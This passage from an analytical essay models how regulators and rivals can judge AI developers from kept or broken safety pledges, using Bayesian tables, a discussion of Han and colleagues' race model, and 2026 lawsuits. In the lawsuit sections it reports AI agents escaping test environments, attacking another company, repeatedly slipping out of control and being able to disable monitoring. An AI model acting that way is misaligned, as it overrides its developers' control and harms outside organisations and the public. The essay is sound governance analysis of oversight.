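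The eleventh promise is to hold back a model, and the gain from breaking it is 8. The careful developer keeps it and the opportunist breaks it, so the regulator should expect a breach with probability 0.3. A regulator that had treated all the promises alike, assuming that a careful developer breaks each one with probability 0.1 and an opportunist with probability 0.5, would have been 99.9% sure by then that the developer was careful.

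In practice a regulator can only estimate what a developer would gain. In the next table, the true gain is equally likely to be anywhere within 3 of the estimate, and the starting belief is 0.7.

| Estimated gain from breaking the promise | Opportunists that break it | Careful developers that break it | Probability of "careful" if kept | If broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.70 | Undefined |
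| 3 | 17% | 0% | 0.74 | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | 0% | 0.82 | 0 |
| 7 | 83% | 17% | 0.92 | 0.32 |

As with competitive pressure, keeping a difficult promise is the best evidence in the developer's favour, and breaking an easy one can count against it more than breaking a difficult one. The zeros are too strong because they leave out accidents, and a breach in the first row would almost certainly be accidental.

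The amount a developer would lose by being restricted may also differ between promises. A developer with a valuable reputation has more to lose, so it will keep somewhat larger promises for purely selfish reasons. The regulator should then require a larger sacrifice before drawing any conclusion about the developer's aims.

### A laboratory lending game

Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt tested this kind of reputation in the lending game that Cao and Dang cite in support of sequential equilibrium. A borrower met eight lenders in turn, and each lender knew how the borrower had treated the earlier ones. Each borrower had about a one-in-three chance of being given payoffs that made repayment the better choice. The others earned more from a single loan by defaulting, and the lenders didn't know which kind of borrower they faced. In the sequential equilibrium, borrowers who gain from defaulting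 still repay the early loans, default more often towards the end, and get no more credit after a default.

After participants had played many of these sequences, their behaviour came fairly close to the prediction. The remaining differences made sense if lenders arrived already believing that some borrowers would repay even when the payoffs favoured default, and added this belief to the probability that Camerer and Weigelt had given them.

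The experiment supports the broad pattern in the chain-store models, including good conduct that stops near the end. It gives less support for applying the models' exact predictions to AI developers. The lenders had plenty of practice and knew how many rounds remained, what each kind of borrower earned, and how common each kind was. A regulator has to guess all three and may see only a few important promises come due in a decade.

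### Keeping the record

For each commitment, a regulator should record four things before the promise comes due: the exact wording, an estimate of what the developer would gain by breaking it, the chance that outsiders would discover a breach, and the names of the people who control the decision. It adds the outcome afterwards. Estimating the gain in advance is especially important because, once the outcome is public, the developer's critics will say it gave up nothing by keeping a promise, and its supporters will say it gave up a great deal.

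The regulator then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio that reflects the cost. In the following record, the ratios come from the previous table, and outsiders can see every outcome clearly.

| Commitment | Estimated gain from breaking it | Outcome | Odds of "careful" multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy | 1 | Kept | 1 |
| Publish a report on a new model | 1 | Kept | 1 |
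| Label AI-generated images | 1 | Kept | 1 |
| Give outside testers access before release | 5 | Kept | 2 |
| Hold back a model until a safeguard is ready | 7 | Broken | 0.2 |

The starting odds of 7 to 3 fall to about 0.93 to 1, so the probability that the developer is careful is 0.48. Someone who applied the breach rates of 0.1 and 0.5 to all five promises would get 0.83. The developer kept four of the five promises, but three of those four were so easy to keep that keeping them is not evidence that the developer is careful.

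Promises that depend on the same decision, such as three that a developer breaks by cancelling its testing programme, should count as one piece of evidence. A promise that appears kept should shift the odds less if outsiders would probably have missed a breach.

A regulator should treat the developer as a new actor when different people control its releases or when the owners' interests have changed substantially, for example after a takeover. The regulator then moves its belief about the developer's aims back towards the starting value, whether the old record was good or bad. The belief about the developer's competence needn't change as much if the same engineers remain.

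Replacing the chief executive doesn't always change who controls the developer. Suppose a breach has lowered the regulator's belief to 0.32, the chief executive resigns, and the regulator thinks there is an even chance that the people who really made the decision are still in charge. Its belief should rise to 0.51, which is halfway between 0.32 and 0.7 and still below the threshold. If the old owners chose the successor, even 0.7 may be too high for the new leadership, because an opportunistic owner would look for someone who shared its aims and had a cleaner record.

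## How rivals and regulators should respond

How to respond to a developer depends on the stakes as well as on beliefs about the developer. The regulator in the running example restricts a developer when the probability it assigns to "careful" falls below 0.6. A rival company has different things to lose, so it needs its own threshold.

### A rival's decision about its own pledge

Suppose the rival has also promised to hold back its next model until a safeguard is ready. If it keeps that pledge beside a careful developer, it gains 1, perhaps because customers come to trust the whole industry. If it keeps the pledge beside an opportunist, it loses 2, because the opportunist takes its customers. Dropping the pledge gives it 0. With probability *p* that the developer is careful, the expected gain from keeping the pledge is

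*p* − 2 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2,

which is positive only when *p* is above about 0.67.

At the starting belief of 0.7, the rival keeps its pledge because it expects a small gain of 0.1 from doing so. A breach under heavy competitive pressure lowers the belief to 0.61. The regulator does nothing at that level, but the rival now expects to lose 0.17 by keeping its pledge, so it drops the pledge and the public loses a second safeguard.

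A regulator that foresees this should include it in its own calculation. If the rival's withdrawal would cause the public a loss of 1, and restricting the developer would prevent it, the expected loss from leaving the developer alone rises to 6 × (1 − *p*) + 1. The regulator's threshold then rises from 0.6 to 0.7, so it restricts the developer when *p* is 0.61.

The rival probably cares less about the developer's aims than about what the developer will do next. Suppose that relying on the developer to wait next time gains the rival 1 if the developer waits and loses it 2 if it doesn't. The rival should then rely on the developer only if the probability of waiting is above 0.67. After a breach under heavy pressure, that probability is 0.74 if conditions return to normal and 0.28 if the pressure continues. Under continuing pressure, even certainty that the developer is careful would raise it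 only to 0.4, because careful developers break 60% of such promises. The rival should therefore focus on forecasting whether the pressure will continue.

Regulators usually have milder options than restriction, too. Suppose the regulator can order continuous outside monitoring of the developer's tests and releases. Monitoring results in a loss of 1 if the developer is careful, and still leaves a loss of 2 if it is an opportunist. The table gives the expected losses at four beliefs from earlier examples.

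| Evidence | Probability of "careful" | Leave alone | Monitor | Restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach under ordinary conditions | 0.32 | 4.09 | 1.68 | 1.27 |
| Breach, pressure unknown | 0.54 | 2.77 | 1.46 | 2.15 |
| Breach under heavy pressure | 0.61 | 2.35 | 1.39 | 2.43 |
| Promise kept under ordinary conditions | 0.81 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 3.23 |

Monitoring is the best choice whenever the regulator's belief is between 0.4 and 0.8. With only two options, the regulator had to decide whether its belief was 0.54 or 0.61, which depended on guesses about pressure that nobody could confirm. With monitoring as a third option, it would monitor at either value. It would also have monitored this developer before any breach, when its belief was 0.7.

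### What one breach says about other developers

If developers face the same pressure, a breach by one is evidence about what the others will do. Suppose, as before, that heavy pressure and ordinary conditions are equally likely, and that either would affect the whole industry. The regulator initially gives each developer a 0.46 probability of breaking its promise. After developer A breaks its promise, the probability of heavy pressure rises to 0.76, which raises the probability that developer B will break its promise to 0.58. A's breach gives no information about B's aims, so the regulator's belief about them stays at 0.7.

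B's conduct then changes the regulator's opinion of A. If B keeps its promise, heavy pressure becomes a less likely explanation for A's breach, and the probability that A is careful falls from 0.54 to 0.48. If B breaks its promise too, that probability rises to 0.58 instead. The next table gives the same calculation for larger groups in which every developer breaks its promise.

| Developers that broke similar promises together | Probability of heavy pressure | Probability that each is careful |
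|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.97 | Just under 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

If five developers break the same commitment, four of them because of pressure, a regulator that judges each one separately and can only restrict it or do nothing would restrict one and excuse four. The regulator would be right about the developers' aims, but the public would still face four models without safeguards. When pressure explains the breaches, the regulator should try to reduce the pressure, for example with a release rule that covers every developer.

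A lawsuit from November 2026 shows how easily evidence about one company gets applied to others. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that acted without human control. The incidents cited in its opening paragraph involve OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. If all five companies test their models in similar ways, those incidents are a reason to inspect all five. But they are not evidence of what Google or SpaceX intended.

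### Deterring breaches without discouraging pledges

In the game where both types might keep their promises, an opportunist gains 3 from an early release and loses 4 from restriction. It therefore keeps its promise only if the chance of restriction after a breach is at least 0.75.

A regulator that acts on its beliefs can't always supply that probability. If the developer knows a breach under heavy pressure will leave the regulator's belief at 0.61, it knows the regulator won't restrict it. A fixed legal penalty avoids this problem because a court can impose it whatever anyone believes about the developer's aims. However, the court will sometimes punish developers that are probably careful.

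Penalties also affect whether developers make promises in the first place. Suppose publishing a pledge is worth 1 to a developer, but there is an even chance that the pledge will later become impossible to keep. With a penalty of 4 for any departure, publishing is worth

1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1,

so the developer publishes nothing. It would publish only if the penalty were below 2, but deterring the opportunist takes an expected penalty of at least 3. No single penalty can achieve both.

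The regulator could instead keep the penalty of 4 for breaches but reduce it to 1 for revisions the developer announces in advance. Publishing is then worth 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. But an opportunist could announce a revision whenever it wanted to release early, gaining 3 and losing only 1. The lower penalty works only if announcing a revision removes most of that gain. If each month of notice reduced the gain from an early release by 0.5, a notice period of more than four months would bring it below 1, and the opportunist would have no reason to revise a promise it could keep. A revision that takes effect on the day it is announced should get little or no reduction in the penalty.

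The right penalty also depends on how hard the promise is to keep. A developer can almost always publish a report on time. If the chance that it can't is 5%, publishing the pledge is worth 0.8 even with a penalty of 4. A promise to solve a research problem by a certain date is much riskier, and the same penalty would deter most developers from making it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem for AI agents that deal with one another. Agents that can't make credible commitments may miss gains that would benefit them all, but rigid or mistaken commitments are also a risk.

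### A model in which developers may decline to promise

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) is more optimistic about sanctions. It models a race between pairs of development teams. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves *s* times as fast. The first team to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. A team that skips precautions has an accident with probability *r*, and if it does, it loses everything it has won.

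When the prize is much larger than the other payoffs, two conditions divide the possible races into three zones. Two teams that both skip precautions reach the prize *s* times as fast as two safe teams, but keep it only with probability 1 − *r*. Skipping is therefore better for the pair when *s* × (1 − *r*) is above 1. Whether teams will skip depends on how each choice does against both kinds of opponent. A safe team gets half the prize against another safe team and nothing against one that skips, while a team that skips gets the whole prize against a safe team and half against another that skips. Safety does better in this comparison only when 3*s* × (1 − *r*) is below 1.

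With *s* = 1.5, the main value that Han and colleagues use, the boundaries lie at accident risks of about 0.33 and 0.78. The teams take risks below 0.33 and act safely above 0.78, and in each range they do better that way. Between the boundaries, both teams would do better if both were safe, but competition leads them to skip precautions.

Han and colleagues then let teams agree beforehand to be safe. An agreement holds only if both teams join it, and a team that breaks it loses speed. There are five strategies:

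| Strategy | Willing to commit? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Safe signer | Yes | Takes precautions under an agreement, skips them otherwise, never punishes |
| Punishing signer | Yes | The same, but also punishes a partner that breaks the agreement |
| Cheat | Yes | Skips precautions anyway |
| Safe outsider | No | Always takes precautions |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always skips precautions |

Han and colleagues model a population of 100 teams, which tend to copy strategies that earn more and occasionally try a new one at random. They calculate how much time the population spends with each strategy in the long run. In one version, a signer that punishes its partner slows itself down too. In another, an outside institution does the punishing instead of the signers.

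Teams that openly take risks dominate when the accident risk is low. Teams that sign and punish dominate in the lower part of the middle zone, and teams that act safely without signing take over as the risk rises further. In each case the result is close to what is best for the teams. Without agreements, punishing all risk-taking suppresses it even when the accident risk is low, if the punishment is powerful and easy to impose. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A weak punishment leaves too much risk-taking in the middle zone. Agreements reduce both problems, whether the other team or an institution punishes, although some cheats survive when punishment is inefficient.

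Han and colleagues' model supports punishing developers that promise and cheat while leaving alone those that openly decline to promise. However, teams in the model can always keep their agreements, so a harsh penalty never deters honest teams from signing. That is why the model doesn't show the conflict between deterring breaches and encouraging pledges. If half of all agreements became impossible to keep, honest signers would be penalized along with the cheats.

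Two other assumptions limit how far a regulator can rely on the result. The first is that teams detect and punish cheating during the race, whereas a breach of a safety commitment may stay hidden for months. The second is that an accident harms only the team that took the risk. If accidents also harmed the public, open risk-taking would be the best outcome over a smaller range, and leaving developers free to decline would be harder to defend.

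### California's case against OpenAI

Regulators have begun to treat safety assurances as grounds for a lawsuit. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, four months after its models escaped a test environment and attacked another company. The state claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law and that its testing is a public nuisance. The first claim covers misleading statements as well as unsafe conduct, so the state doesn't have to show that each statement was a binding promise.

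The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) identifies several of OpenAI's assurances as misleading. According to the state, OpenAI told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and that it had robust monitoring, test environments strong enough to contain its models, and appropriate safeguards throughout development. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. After the filing, International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) noted that no court had ruled on either claim.

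The state draws a conclusion about OpenAI's aims from these events, calling the July attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. But some of the allegations fit incompetence equally well. The state says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring them would suggest that OpenAI doesn't care enough, while missing them would suggest that its monitoring is poor. Internal messages about the signs could show which happened.

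OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that California's suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he added that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

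The first part of this reply has support. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Johnson (2026) adds in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If careful companies have such incidents too, an incident alone is weak evidence about a developer's aims.

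The reply doesn't address the charge about the assurances, though. A company can suffer the same failure as its competitors and still have described its oversight less honestly. In the running example, if 80% of careful developers and 90% of opportunists would have an incident like this, the incident lowers the probability of "careful" only from 0.70 to 0.67. If a court then found that the developer had overstated its oversight, which 20% of careful developers and 50% of opportunists might do, the probability would fall to 0.45. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for OpenAI, but they show why the dispute over what OpenAI told the public matters more for judging its aims than the attack does.

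The state also relies on its claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without comparable figures for other developers, an observer can't tell whether 80 is high. The state also cites other OpenAI disclosures, including an October report that agents inside the company could disable monitoring. If prosecutors build cases mainly from what a developer volunteers, other developers will volunteer less. A regulator can limit this effect by penalising false assurances and withheld evidence more heavily than incidents that a developer reports promptly.

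The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding evidence. It says the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. An opportunist has more to hide, so a refusal to answer would be some evidence against the company. But at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT caused its users, and any company in that position has a legal reason to say as little as possible.

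California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the other remedies matter far more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments. These requirements resemble the middle option in the running example. A careful developer would lose little by complying, so a court could reasonably impose them without deciding what OpenAI's aims are.

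Other officials have asked for more. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) describes a letter in which 15 states, not including California, told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the testing that led to the attack until it could show the testing was safe. The last demand puts the burden of proof on OpenAI and in effect sets a very high threshold for leaving it alone, which makes sense if the states think another escape could do far more damage than a delay.

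The Federal Trade Commission has its own inquiry. An inquiry can be more useful than a lawsuit for judging a developer's type if investigators ask several companies the same questions, because the answers would provide the comparison that the figure of 80 lacks.

### Pledges that depend on competitors

Rivals have responded to one another mainly by changing their own promises. In its current safety policy, for instance, Anthropic makes some promises to delay a model depend on how strong its competitors' safety measures are. A clause like this allows a developer to stop delaying a model because a competitor has broken a commitment.

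A clause that frees a developer from its commitment when a competitor breaks a similar one can fail even if nobody cheats. Suppose two developers each promise to wait as long as the other does, and every year there is a 5% chance that one of them wrongly concludes that the other has released an unprotected model. The chance that the arrangement lasts ten years is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. Such mistakes are more likely if the clause lets a developer act because a competitor is "about to" release a model than if it requires a confirmed release. The developers could reduce them further by agreeing that an outside body must confirm the facts before either may use the clause.

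Rivals can also match each other's stricter promises. In September 2026, OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company. A promise to match is weak evidence that a developer is careful, because refusing a public challenge would look bad for careful developers and opportunists alike. If 95% of careful developers and 85% of opportunists would agree to match, agreement raises the probability of "careful" only from 0.70 to 0.72. If 90% of the careful developers and 40% of the opportunists that agreed then kept the promise, keeping it would raise the probability to 0.85, and breaking it would lower the probability to 0.30.

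Observers can check whether a developer has kept such a promise by asking who the evaluators are, when they started, which models and records they can see, and whether they can publish criticism without the company's permission. The right to publish matters most, because an opportunistic developer risks little by giving evaluators access if it controls what they say afterwards.

Embedded evaluators would help a rival even if they revealed nothing about the developer's aims. If they quickly warned the rival that the developer had stopped waiting, it could change its own plans before it lost many customers. If this cut the rival's loss from keeping its pledge alongside an opportunist from 2 to 0.5, its threshold for keeping the pledge would fall from 0.67 to 0.33, so a belief of 0.61 would be enough for it to do so.

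A law that binds everyone solves the rival's problem more directly, and OpenAI has asked for one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that the company, which opposed SB 53 before it passed, now wants the law to cover models still in training or under evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI suggested defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The request is weak evidence about OpenAI's aims, because an opportunist expecting stricter rules anyway would also prefer rules that bind its competitors, but the merits of the amendment don't depend on those aims.

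### How much each response would reveal

After a breach that leaves the belief at 0.61, the regulator could gather more evidence before deciding whether to restrict the developer. It could inspect the developer without notice, commission an audit of whether the developer follows its own procedures, or check whether the developer meets a legal duty. It could also watch how the developer acts under a conditional pledge, such as a promise to wait if its competitors wait. The pass rates below are guesses, chosen to show how the four tests compare.

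| Response | Careful developers that pass | Opportunists that pass | Probability of "careful" after a pass | After a failure | Reduction in the regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise inspection | 90% | 30% | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.40 |
| Audit of procedures | 95% | 70% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Legal duty with a strong penalty | 98% | 95% | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Conditional pledge, if competitors wait | 90% | 50% | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.93 |

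The last column shows how much each piece of evidence is worth to the regulator, in the same units as its losses. An inspection is worth the most because an opportunist can't easily prepare for it, though it reveals less if the developer can tell when inspectors are watching. An audit is easier to pass because the developer knows in advance what the auditor will check and may have written the procedures itself.

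Compliance with a legal duty is almost no evidence of a developer's aims, because a strong penalty makes both types of developer comply. A rival that sees the developer comply would still drop its own pledge, since its belief of 0.62 is below its threshold of 0.67. But the legal duty changes conduct the most. A regulator worried mainly about the next release should therefore prefer it to an inspection, while a regulator deciding how far to trust a developer on matters that no law covers needs the inspection more.

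The figure for the conditional pledge applies only if the developer's competitors wait. If they don't, the developer may release its model without breaking the pledge, and the belief stays at 0.61. If there is a 50% chance that competitors wait, the pledge is worth 0.47 to the regulator, which is less than the audit. The pledge is worth even less if the developer can influence whether they wait.

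Singer and colleagues argue that governments face an evidence dilemma with AI, because acting early can entrench ineffective policies and acting late can leave the public exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later rules. Disclosure duties and inspections work better together, because disclosures give an inspector specific statements to test and the inspector's findings give the disclosures some credibility. The findings would have to be at least partly public to affect rivals. If an inspection raises the regulator's belief to 0.82 but the result stays secret, the rival's belief remains at 0.61 and the rival drops its pledge.
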